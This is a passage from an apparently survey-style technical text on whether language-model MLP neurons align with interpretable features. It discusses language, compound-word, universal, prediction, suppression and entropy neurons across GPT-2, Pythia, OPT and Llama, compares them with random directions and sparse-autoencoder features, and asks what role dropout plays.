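Such neurons may help the model interpret tokens that occur in several contexts. In Pythia-1B, one neuron is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use the same keyword. The neurons do not match human concepts perfectly. The French neuron also responds to French names in text that is not French, and many of the code neurons are inactive inside code comments. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to a single feature. They stress that this is extremely difficult to prove, because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in an ordinary sample of text.

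In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a German neuron in Pythia-70M more closely. A threshold on this neuron's activation distinguished individual German tokens from English ones with an F1 of 0.97. This is easier than picking out one language among nine, but it doesn't rely on averaging over a passage. They also ablated the neuron more gently, replacing its activation with its average on English text, which preserves any constant contribution that later layers rely on. Loss on German text still rose by more than 10%.

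Quirke and colleagues found that the neuron affects the output in two ways. It directly raises the scores of common German tokens, and it enables later parts of the network to continue common German sequences. Removing the neuron more than doubled the loss on 189 three-token sequences, which they had picked because the neuron mattered for them. The sequences do not align with single neurons, so even this circuit combines a feature on one neuron with features spread over several.

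### Compound words across several neurons

Compound words gave the clearest evidence of features that share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their separate words. For each compound, the probe had to distinguish 2,000 short passages ending in it from 8,000 others. Half of the others ended in the compound's first word followed by something else, and half ended in its second word preceded by something else.

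Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 of Pythia-70M responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". On 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words starting with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 examples would have thought the neuron responded just to that fragment.

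The model can still identify a compound by combining several neurons that each also respond to other phrases. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security", each along with a different set of other phrases. Some of these phrases activate one of the three neurons more strongly than "social security" does, but few activate all three. The sum of the activations therefore separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed.

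This arrangement suits short phrases because only one two-token phrase can end at a given token. Two features that share a neuron are therefore never active at the same time, and the network only has to distinguish which one is present. There are also far more common phrases than neurons, so each phrase cannot have its own neuron. Neither reason involves dropout. Language differs in both respects, since there are few languages and each one affects the prediction of almost every token in a passage.

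### Depth and model size

The compound-word neurons are in early layers, while the neurons for languages and other contexts are mostly in the middle of the network. The weights also suggest that features share neurons more in early layers. A ReLU output model with two hidden units can recover features spaced evenly around a circle exactly, provided that only one is active at a time. With five features, each direction needs a squared length of 1.4 and a bias of −0.45; with twenty, these become 20.4 and −19.4. Crowded features thus require large weights and strongly negative biases, and in all seven Pythia models this combination was much more pronounced in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers. This evidence is indirect, because the construction describes features stored in a vector rather than computed by neurons, and other causes could produce the same weights.

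Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but this varied by type of feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to predict from a few neurons as models grew. There was little change for parts of speech and compound words. For some of the simplest features of spelling and spacing, the smallest models did best.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that increasing model size has two opposing effects on the score of a one-neuron probe. A larger model can dedicate neurons to rarer features, which raises the score. It can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalized for emphasis online. None of these neurons covers all words in capitals, so the one-neuron score for the broad feature falls even though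 the individual neurons have become more specific.

Single neurons also seem to matter less in larger models. Removing one context neuron from the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has 524,288 neurons, raised the loss by 0.2%, compared with 8% for the French neuron in the smallest model. The gap may partly reflect the type of feature, because the context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues show from the largest model respond to the source of a document, such as a patent database, and not to its language.

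### Good probes that mislead

A probe's score depends heavily on the examples it has to tell apart. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the full data. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negative examples to lower the score. Similarly, neurons that seemed to identify athletes in particular sports responded to words about those sports in general, except for the ice hockey neuron, which appeared to respond to Canada.

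In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measures how much neuron responses depend on the surrounding code in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on program code. To find neurons that respond to a Python construct such as a "for" loop, Wilam generates prompts containing the loop and compares them with prompts where "for" appears in another role, such as inside a comment. Changing the mix of surrounding code shifted the pattern of neuron responses more than drawing new prompts from the same mix did, by a median factor of 2.3. Researchers who claim that a neuron represents a concept should therefore specify the kind of text they tested it on.

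Even on suitable text, a neuron that predicts a feature may contribute nothing to the model's output. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons in Pythia-70M that reached an F1 of at least 0.85 for German at some point in training. Removing most of them one at a time had no noticeable effect on the loss. Many could distinguish the languages only briefly, early in training. The German neuron described above had the highest F1 and the largest effect on the loss, but its F1 alone would not have shown how much larger that effect was than the others'.

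Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty with neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. Removing any one of these neurons hardly affected the model's answers about those facts. Earlier layers may already have retrieved the fact, or other neurons may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

Research on larger models shows how much the choice of neurons matters. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) compares two ways of finding neurons for programming languages in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the Python neurons that the first method selected cut Python performance by 82.9%, while removing those that the second selected cut it by 7.7%. Removing 315 Go neurons selected by the first method reduced the Go score from 34.76% to 4.27% and had a negligible effect on Python, whereas removing random neurons harmed performance more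 generally. This is good causal evidence that the selected set is specialized, but not that any single neuron is. Llama's developers also report no dropout rate.

A neuron with a clear role can also have other roles, which treating it as a single feature would miss. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits the weights of individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it into several directions, each tied to a coherent group of vocabulary items. Removing one direction selectively stopped some inputs from activating the neuron or stopped the neuron from promoting some concepts.

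### Neurons compared with random directions

The evidence so far does not show that neurons predict features better than random directions do. A fair test must compare the best neuron with the best of an equal number of random directions, because the best of thousands of directions will predict many features fairly well.

Gurnee and colleagues ran such a test on compound words in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia-1B. They used a Gaussian random matrix to turn each layer's 8,192 neurons into 8,192 random mixtures. They took the 100 neurons and the 100 mixtures with the largest difference in mean activation, fitted a one-dimensional probe to each, and compared the 50 best from each group. On average over five random matrices, the neurons predicted the compounds better than the mixtures did. Probes using several neurons also generally had lower loss than probes using the same number of mixtures.

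Gurnee and colleagues think this understates the alignment, since the task was easy and other clues in the passages may have helped the random mixtures. But some of the advantage may come from the activation function rather than training. A compound word is a conjunction of two tokens, and even a neuron with random weights can respond more strongly to both together than the sum of its responses to each. Running the same comparison on an untrained Pythia would show how much of the advantage arises without training.

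They also compared sparse probes with random directions for all the feature groups and model sizes, but that comparison favours neurons because, at k = 1, it compares a neuron selected from a whole layer with a single random direction. The French neuron therefore has no matched control. This matters because averaging activations over an excerpt removes much of the variation between tokens, and many directions might then separate French from other languages. The token-level activations and the ablation make up for some of this, but neither compares the neuron with the best of 2,048 random directions.

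De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, later applied a matched control to many more features, though they tested residual coordinates instead of MLP neurons. Their 12 models included Pythia-160M, two Llama 3.2 models and four sizes of GPT-2. For each feature, they found the coordinate that correlated with it most strongly on one set of examples and measured the correlation again on another set. They then repeated the procedure after random rotations.

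The original coordinates did better on average for every type of feature. The advantage in correlation ranged from 0.018 for whether a sentence is grammatical to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly a word relates to senses such as sight and hearing. This advantage appeared in all 12 models for grammar and in 9 to 11 of them for the other types. But a rotation fitted to the features did far better than the original coordinates, so most of the relevant structure was not on single axes.

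GPT-2 used dropout of 0.1 and Pythia used none, yet the original coordinates did better on grammar in both, so a slight alignment of residual coordinates doesn't require dropout. The compound-word test in Pythia-1B, which very probably had no dropout, supports the same conclusion for MLP neurons, because they outperformed an equal number of random mixtures. The French and German neurons are much stronger examples of a feature on a single axis, but the evidence that they don't require dropout comes from activation patterns and ablations, without a matched rotation for comparison.

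## Neurons that recur across training seeds in GPT-2 and Pythia

The compound-word test compared neurons with random mixtures inside a single model. Another test is to retrain the model from a different random seed. The second run starts from unrelated weights, so only the architecture and the data can make its neurons correspond to those of the first. If both runs produce a neuron that is active on the same tokens, the neuron basis matters to how these networks store that feature.

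Gurnee and colleagues (2024) call neurons that recur across training seeds universal. They searched for them in replicas of GPT-2, which were trained with dropout of 0.1 on sublayer outputs, and in Pythia-160M, which was trained without dropout. Among released models, this is the closest to a matched comparison of MLP neurons with and without dropout.

### Excess correlation

The main experiment used five versions of GPT-2 medium, labelled a to e, which differed only in their random seed. Gurnee and colleagues ran all five on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text dataset. For each neuron in model a, they found the neuron in each of the other four models whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Storing all the activations for two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept running sums and calculated the correlations from those.

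The best of 98,304 candidates may correlate fairly well even if no neuron is special, so Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the best match among an equal number of random mixtures, made layer by layer. The excess correlation of neuron i is this difference, averaged over the other four models:

excess(i) = average over m of [max_j corr(i, neuron j of m) − max_j corr(i, mixture j of m)]

Suppose one neuron in model b correlates with neuron i at 0.9, and the other 4,095 neurons in its layer vary just as much but are uncorrelated with neuron i. Each mixture contains only a little of the matching neuron, so the best of the layer's 4,096 mixtures correlates with neuron i at about 0.05, and the excess is about 0.85. If model b instead stores the same feature as a pattern across many neurons, single neurons and mixtures both correlate weakly with neuron i, and the excess is close to zero.

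Comparing the neurons with the mixtures tests the neuron basis directly, because the two contain the same information and differ only in their axes. Untrained neurons are also unlikely to score highly, because neurons with different random weights probably would not respond to the same tokens.

The search can compare neurons one by one because it needs no fitted rotation between models, unlike the comparison of residual streams in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*.

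Universality is a stricter standard than alignment, because an aligned neuron can still have a low score. It might respond to exactly one feature, which model b splits between two neurons or has no neuron for.

### Universal neurons with and without dropout

Gurnee and colleagues count a neuron as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, a threshold they say has no principled basis. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed. They report this share as 1.23%, slightly less than the count implies. They then repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

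| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 98,304 | 36,864 |
| Dropout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Training text | OpenWebText | OpenWebText | the Pile |
| Position encoding | absolute | absolute | rotary |
| Numerical precision | 32-bit | 32-bit | 16-bit |
| Universal neurons | 4.16% | 1.23% | 1.26% |

About 460 neurons in Pythia-160M have close counterparts in other seeds, which match them better than random mixtures of neurons do. This is good evidence that some neurons can align with features without dropout.

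The share of recurring neurons also does not track dropout across the three models. The two GPT-2 sizes had the same dropout rate, yet their shares differ by a factor of more than three, while GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M have almost equal shares. GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M also have nearly identical distributions of best correlations, baselines and excess correlations, and GPT-2 small differs from both.

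However, these results do not rule out an effect of dropout. GPT-2 small, which was trained with dropout, has over three times as many universal neurons as Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow. If so, GPT-2 medium's low share could come from its size and Pythia-160M's from the absence of dropout. Repeating the experiment on several seeds of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers like GPT-2 medium, would help test this explanation. If it is right, Pythia-410M's share should be well below 1.23%.

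The gap between the two small models could equally come from their training text, precision or position encoding. Some evidence suggests that position encoding affects which neurons form. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) trained two 125-million-parameter models, one with position encodings and one without, and only the first developed neurons that switch on and off repeatedly along the text. Using rotary encoding is a smaller change than removing position encodings, but it might also matter.

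The difference between the GPT-2 sizes may be partly an artifact of the score. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the share of universal neurons could shrink in a larger model merely because the baseline, the best random mixture, improves faster than the best neuron. Having more mixtures would raise the baseline only slightly, since the highest of 98,304 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 5% higher than the highest of 36,864. Other changes with size could still raise it, and the paper recommends one fixed baseline for all sizes.

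### Universal neurons during training

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five seeds of GPT-2 small through training. They used 5 million tokens and compared model a with each of the other four separately, instead of averaging the excess over them.

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (a quarter of training) | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
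| 200,000 (half) | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 (three quarters) | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most universal neurons were already present at the first checkpoint, and over 80% of them (more than 90% in the last two layers) were still universal at later ones. The threshold affects the share of neurons counted as universal far more than the checkpoint does. Moving it by 0.1 roughly doubles or halves the share. Because the threshold is arbitrary, the 1–5% figure is less informative than comparisons between models at the same threshold.

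Nandan and colleagues also found that setting universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. They report that removing all non-universal neurons changed very little. That would mean GPT-2 small barely uses about 95% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. The result for universal neurons is more plausible, but without a credible comparison group it's difficult to say how unusual their influence is.

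### Activations of universal neurons

In all three models, Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer and a strongly negative input bias, so they are inactive on most tokens. Their inputs, measured before the activation function, also have high skew and kurtosis, meaning that the values are usually negative but occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one rare feature. For most other neurons, the skew is about 0 and the kurtosis about 3, as in a normal distribution. The GELU can't be directly responsible for this contrast, because the inputs are measured before it is applied.

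To find out what universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token with a yes or no, such as whether it contains a digit. The score is the fraction of the variance in a neuron's activation that disappears once the label is known:

1 − [(1 − β) Var(v | no) + β Var(v | yes)] / Var(v)

Here v is the neuron's activation and β is the share of tokens with the label "yes". A neuron with one fixed value on digits and another on everything else would score 1. In the GPT-2 replicas, the neurons fell into a few families:

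- **Unigram neurons** respond to one word or part of a word. They are the most common family and are mostly in the first two layers.
- **Alphabet neurons** respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. There are universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 English letters.
- **Previous-token neurons** respond to the token before the current one, for example when it contains a comma. They are most common in layers 4 to 6.
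- **Position neurons** depend on how far into the text a token is, whatever the token. They are mostly in the first three layers.
- **Syntax neurons** respond to properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and occur throughout the network.
- **Semantic neurons** respond to topics or contexts, such as medical text or places in Canada.

The semantic family is probably undercounted, because topics are hard to label automatically. The French and German neurons in Pythia-70M would belong to this family. The families don't show whether dropout affects which features get their own neuron, because Gurnee and colleagues did not make a comparable catalogue for Pythia.

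### Prediction and suppression neurons

One can also classify a neuron by its effect on the output. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by the neuron's output weights gives one number per vocabulary token, which approximates how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's score. For a neuron with random weights, these numbers would roughly follow a normal distribution. If their kurtosis is very high, the neuron affects a few tokens much more than the rest, which must result from training.

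Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron with high kurtosis a prediction neuron if its skew is positive and a suppression neuron if its skew is negative. In GPT-2 medium, one prediction neuron raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. One suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens containing an open parenthesis. Partition neurons raise the scores of one large part of the vocabulary and lower the scores of the other, such as tokens that begin with a space and tokens that don't. Almost all universal neurons in the later layers belong to one of these three types.

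Suppression neurons are most active when the next token is one of those they suppress. A neuron that lowers the scores of years, for instance, is often active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them.

In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. The pattern is largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The Pythia result is further evidence that neurons can take on specific roles without dropout, and it comes from larger models than the comparison across seeds. It lacks a random-rotation control, though mixing the output weights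 of thousands of neurons should largely remove effects on small sets of tokens.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found the same order in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. The share of prediction neurons peaked at about 85% of the network's depth. Phi models had by far the most of both types, with nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons in a layer. It's unclear whether GPT-2 or Pythia had more, because the paper describes GPT-2 as having more prediction neurons than Pythia but puts Phi at 5 to 8 times the density of GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times that of Pythia, which suggests the opposite.

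The pattern extends to looped models, which pass each token through some of their layers several times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the shares of both types tend to change with depth much as they do in ordinary models. In most of the looped models, these neurons are mainly in the final layers, which run only once.

### Entropy neurons

A few neurons in the last layer have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the score of any token. Gurnee and colleagues found one in GPT-2 medium and proposed that it works through the final normalization. The neuron makes the residual stream vector longer, normalization then shrinks the whole vector, and all token scores move closer together. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 4 and 2, which correspond to probabilities of 88% and 12%. Halving both scores changes the probabilities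 to 73% and 27%. These neurons are called entropy neurons because spreading probability more evenly raises the entropy of the prediction.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how these neurons avoid changing individual scores. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to almost zero, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions. A random direction would have only about an eighth of its length there, so finding single neurons that lie almost entirely in this small space is a strong sign of structure in the neuron basis.

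To measure how much of a neuron's effect works through the final normalization, Stolfo and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at its average and recorded how much the model's loss changed, then repeated this with the normalization factor held constant. The part of the effect that disappeared in the second measurement works through normalization. For entropy neurons, this was about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B.

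Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout encourages entropy neurons to form, which would fit the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia. Llama 2 is harder to reconcile with this idea because it was probably trained without dropout, like Pythia, yet its entropy neurons resemble those of GPT-2. Pythia does have entropy neurons, so they don't require dropout, although they may be weaker without it.

Entropy neurons also occur in later models. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) selected them from the last layers of five models: 2 per thousand neurons in GPT-2, 1.5 in Phi-1.5, 1.1 in Pythia-1.4B, 1 in Mistral-7B and 0.7 in Llama-3-8B. They deliberately picked only the clearest cases, so these figures don't estimate how common such neurons are. In Llama-3-8B, the selected neurons had smaller output weights than other neurons, so a search for large weights, as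 in GPT-2, would have missed them.

Tighidet and colleagues then gave the models false statements, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and asked them to complete the same sentence again. In 0.1–1.0% of cases, fixing the entropy neurons at their average activation changed whether the model repeated the false statement, gave the true answer or did neither. This rate was higher than for nearly all of 100 random sets of neurons from the same layer in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, and higher than for about nine in ten sets in Pythia and Mistral. The effect is small in absolute terms, and the comparison is with other neurons, not random directions.

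### Duplicate neurons

Many universal neurons seem to have near-copies in the same model. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the token that marks the beginning of a text. This is puzzling because one neuron with larger output weights could have the same effect and free the others for different features. The researchers consider five explanations for this duplication.

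1. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, may favor spreading work over several neurons.
2. Dropout may favor redundancy.
3. The copies may be left over from an earlier stage of training.
4. The neurons may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones.
5. Each neuron may detect the feature with its own errors, so that averaging several of them gives a more accurate result.

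They doubt the second explanation because dropout in these models acts on block outputs, where it gives copies in the same layer no advantage.

Weight decay doesn't obviously favor copies either. For a ReLU neuron, doubling the input weights and bias and halving the output weights leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. If the product of the lengths of its input and output weight vectors is P, the lowest possible sum of the squared lengths is 2P. Splitting the neuron into two copies with half the effect each gives a minimum of P per copy, so the total is still 2P. GELU neurons can't be rescaled exactly this way, so weight decay could still slightly favor or discourage copies.

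Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons' weights and found very few exact duplicates. They take this as support for the last two explanations, since both predict neurons that behave alike on common text without being identical. The weights were more similar in GPT-2 small than in GPT-2 medium, even though both models had the same dropout rate.

Dropout may still create redundancy between layers. Lad and colleagues deleted whole layers and found that GPT-2's performance generally suffered less than Pythia's. They suspect, but do not claim to have shown, that dropout made GPT-2 more redundant. They also note that GPT-2's layers contain fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less.

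### Neurons in OPT

Voita and colleagues studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT was trained with dropout of 0.1. It uses the ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, which makes it easy to count when each neuron is active. The same method can't be applied to random mixtures of neurons, because they are almost never exactly zero.

Many neurons in the first half of the network were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were dead. These neurons may be useless or respond to something too rare to appear in the sample.

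Many of the remaining neurons in these layers detect particular tokens. Voita and colleagues count a neuron as a token detector if at most five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations and it is active at least 95% of the time when one of them appears. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons. The tokens a neuron detects are usually forms of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Different layers mostly detect different tokens, so together they cover over 10,000. More than 80% of the detectors also write a vector that points away from the tokens they detect, which helps remove the current word from the residual stream before the model predicts the next one. Voita and colleagues found similar specialization for sequences of two and three tokens.

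Other neurons depend mainly on position. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of them are active over different ranges of positions, and together they cover the whole text without redundancy. Larger models encode position less precisely.

Unigram and position neurons appear in both OPT and the GPT-2 replicas, two model families trained with dropout. OPT's ReLU and GPT-2's GELU both privilege the neuron basis even without dropout, so these neurons should not be attributed to dropout. Voita and colleagues cite the activation function as the reason to expect meaningful neurons.

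The 350-million-parameter OPT model is an exception. It has no dead neurons, and its neurons are not selective for particular tokens as those in the other OPT models are. It also applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP block, whereas the others apply it before. The developers describe using dropout throughout the suite, so this model is evidence against the claim that dropout is sufficient for neurons to specialize in particular tokens. It is not a complete counterexample to alignment, because it has position neurons and might have neurons for features that Voita and colleagues did not test.

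### Neurons without a counterpart

Gurnee and colleagues read their result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. The share of universal neurons alone doesn't establish this, because a network has far more possible features than neurons. Every neuron could represent a single, easily interpreted feature, yet few neurons would be universal if those features differed between seeds. The activation statistics make this less likely. If most non-universal neurons each responded to one rare feature, their inputs should be as skewed as those of universal neurons, but they usually resemble a bell curve, as one would expect of neurons that combine many features.

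The universal neurons may nevertheless be among the most stable parts of a network's representation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes two sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds on the MLP output of one layer of Gemma 3 4B, each with 262,144 features. Only 4.39% of the features closely matched the output direction of a single neuron, but they accounted for 19.2% of all feature activations. Of the features that matched a neuron, 83.4% also appeared in the other autoencoder, compared with 1.2% of the rest, so 76.1% of the features that recurred were essentially single neurons. Both autoencoders therefore learned some of the same neuron directions, even though they could have learned any direction. Only the autoencoders' seeds differed, so the experiment can't show whether another training run of Gemma would produce the same neurons.

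## Scoring neuron descriptions against random directions and learned features

Knowing whether a neuron recurs across seeds is not enough to tell whether it responds to something a person could name. Another approach is to measure how well a short English description predicts when a unit is active. Language models can write and check the descriptions, so researchers can apply the same procedure to thousands of neurons and to random directions.

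### How the score works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes its three parts. The subject model is the network under study, here the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. The explainer, GPT-4, reads passages on which a neuron is most active and writes a short description of the neuron. The simulator, also a large language model, then uses only the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. If the description is "legal terminology", for example, the simulator might predict 10 for "lawyer", 8 for "court" and 0 for the words between them.

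The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. A perfect description scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.

Most GPT-2 neurons scored poorly. OpenAI's summary of the work reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. It also reports that training models with different activation functions improved the scores, so training choices other than dropout could also affect how describable neurons are.

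The procedure works for any rule that turns a layer's activations h into one number per token. For neuron j that number is h_j, and for a random direction r it is the dot product r·h. For a typical SAE feature it is ReLU(m·h + b), where m is a learned direction and b is a learned offset. The offset is usually negative, so the feature is inactive unless h has a large component along m.

### Better than random and best available

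The neuron basis is special, or aligned, if neurons score higher on average than random directions. Learned directions may score even higher, which would make them better units for explaining the network but would not be evidence against basis alignment.

A neuron can correlate with a feature much more strongly than a random direction does, but much less strongly than a learned direction does. Suppose a layer has 2,048 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and a feature's direction is a unit vector with a component of 0.5 on one neuron and the rest spread thinly over the others. That neuron's correlation with the feature is 0.5, while a typical random direction's is about 0.02. An SAE that learns the feature's direction could reach a correlation close to 1.

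Bills and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that were easier to describe than its neurons. They started from random directions in layer 10, then repeatedly described each one and adjusted it to better match the simulator's predictions. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This comparison favors the optimized directions because the procedure maximizes the score itself. Still, GPT-2 was trained with dropout, and its neurons were evidently not the most describable directions in the layer.

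Comparing average scores can also miss a small number of well-aligned neurons. In Pythia-160M, 1.26% of neurons were universal. If those neurons scored 0.7 higher than random directions and all the others scored the same as random directions, the average for neurons would be less than 0.01 above the average for random directions.

### Residual coordinates and MLP neurons in Pythia

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the score to Pythia-70M. They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and, for each unit, found the 20 fragments that activated it most. GPT-4 wrote a description from five of these, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict the unit's activations on another five of the 20 and on five random fragments. This mixture, called top-and-random scoring, is a compromise, because ten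 purely random fragments would rarely include a strong activation of a rare feature.

In their main comparison, they scored the interpretability of 150 units of each kind in the residual stream: SAE features, the original coordinates, random directions, and directions from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The SAE features scored highest, by a wide margin in the early layers, but they were about level with ICA by layer 4 and had almost no advantage in the last layer. The original coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions.

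An earlier post from the same project, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, reports a different result for layer 2, where the coordinates scored well above random directions and about as high as the SAE features. The post attributes the high scores partly to top-and-random scoring. Some coordinates stay high throughout a fragment, such as a fragment made up mostly of numbers. A description like "numeric values" then separates the top fragments from the random ones without explaining any of the variation within them.

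The effect can be large. Suppose a coordinate averages 8 on the strong fragments and 1 on the random ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. A simulator that predicts 8 for every token in the strong fragments and 1 for every other token reaches a correlation of 0.87, even though it makes the same prediction for every token in a fragment. When the post evaluated the strong and random fragments separately, the SAE features scored higher than the coordinates on both.

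This does not fully explain the coordinates' advantage over random directions, because random directions were scored the same way. The post concludes that some features that persist over a whole fragment are partly aligned with the coordinates. That would fit the slight alignment that de Varda and colleagues found by correlating coordinates with labelled features. The later null result may have been too imprecise to show this alignment. If scores vary between units with a standard deviation of about 0.2, the difference between two averages of 150 units each has a standard error of about 0.02.

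The evidence for MLP neurons is more limited. In the post, an SAE learned 2,048 features from the 2,048 neurons of layer 1. Scoring was expensive, so only 40 to 150 units of each kind were scored. The SAE features scored higher than both the neurons and random directions. About the first 30 PCA directions were highly interpretable, but the rest were no better than neurons. The post draws no conclusion about whether the neurons scored higher than random directions, the comparison that matters for neuron-basis alignment.

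Cunningham and colleagues extended the MLP experiment to other layers and reported mixed success. Many SAE features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never activated. With twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features might be active enough to score. In the middle and later layers, the active features may not have covered everything the neurons represent.

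### Descriptions for every neuron in Llama 3.1

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the interpretability lab Transluce described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model whose developers report no dropout. Because Llama's gated neurons can be strongly positive or strongly negative, they described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. One neuron's most positive activations include some on mentions of the US east coast, while its most negative ones are on text about places in the Pacific Northwest.

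Choi and colleagues had an explainer write 25 candidate descriptions for each direction, then kept the one that scored best. A simulator fine-tuned for this task scored the descriptions on 20 strongly activating passages and five random ones. Five descriptions of one neuron scored between 0.01 and 0.86, and the best described it as responding to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". A neuron with a low score may therefore have a pattern that the explainer missed.

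On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert could revise each description after seeing its score. The fine-tuned simulator might have favoured the automatic descriptions because it had learned from similar ones. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with an ordinary language model as the simulator, and the scores fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's.

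These results make it hard to argue that most neurons in a model like Llama are indescribable. However, they provide little evidence about neuron-basis alignment, because Choi and colleagues did not score random directions. Choosing the best of 25 descriptions would raise the scores of random directions too.

These scores also don't show that training without dropout made Llama's neurons easier to describe than GPT-2's. Bills and colleagues' average for GPT-2 was 0.151, but their study and Choi and colleagues' used different texts, explainers, simulators and prompts. Changing the simulator alone moved Choi and colleagues' average by 0.23, so scores are comparable only within a study.

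### Neurons, random directions and learned features on one scale

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) scored all three kinds of unit on the same scale, replacing the simulator with two tests that take less compute. In detection, a language model reads the description and judges which passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both tests.

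Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions from 40 examples per unit. The tests used 100 passages that did not activate the unit and 100 that did, drawn evenly from weak to strong activations. Paulo and colleagues treated only the 32 or 256 most active neurons at each token as active.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Any unit with a random description | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Features of an untrained SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
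| Gemma 2 9B neurons, top 256 per token | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B neurons, top 32 per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons, top 256 per token | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons, top 32 per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B SAE on MLP outputs | 0.79 | 0.79 |
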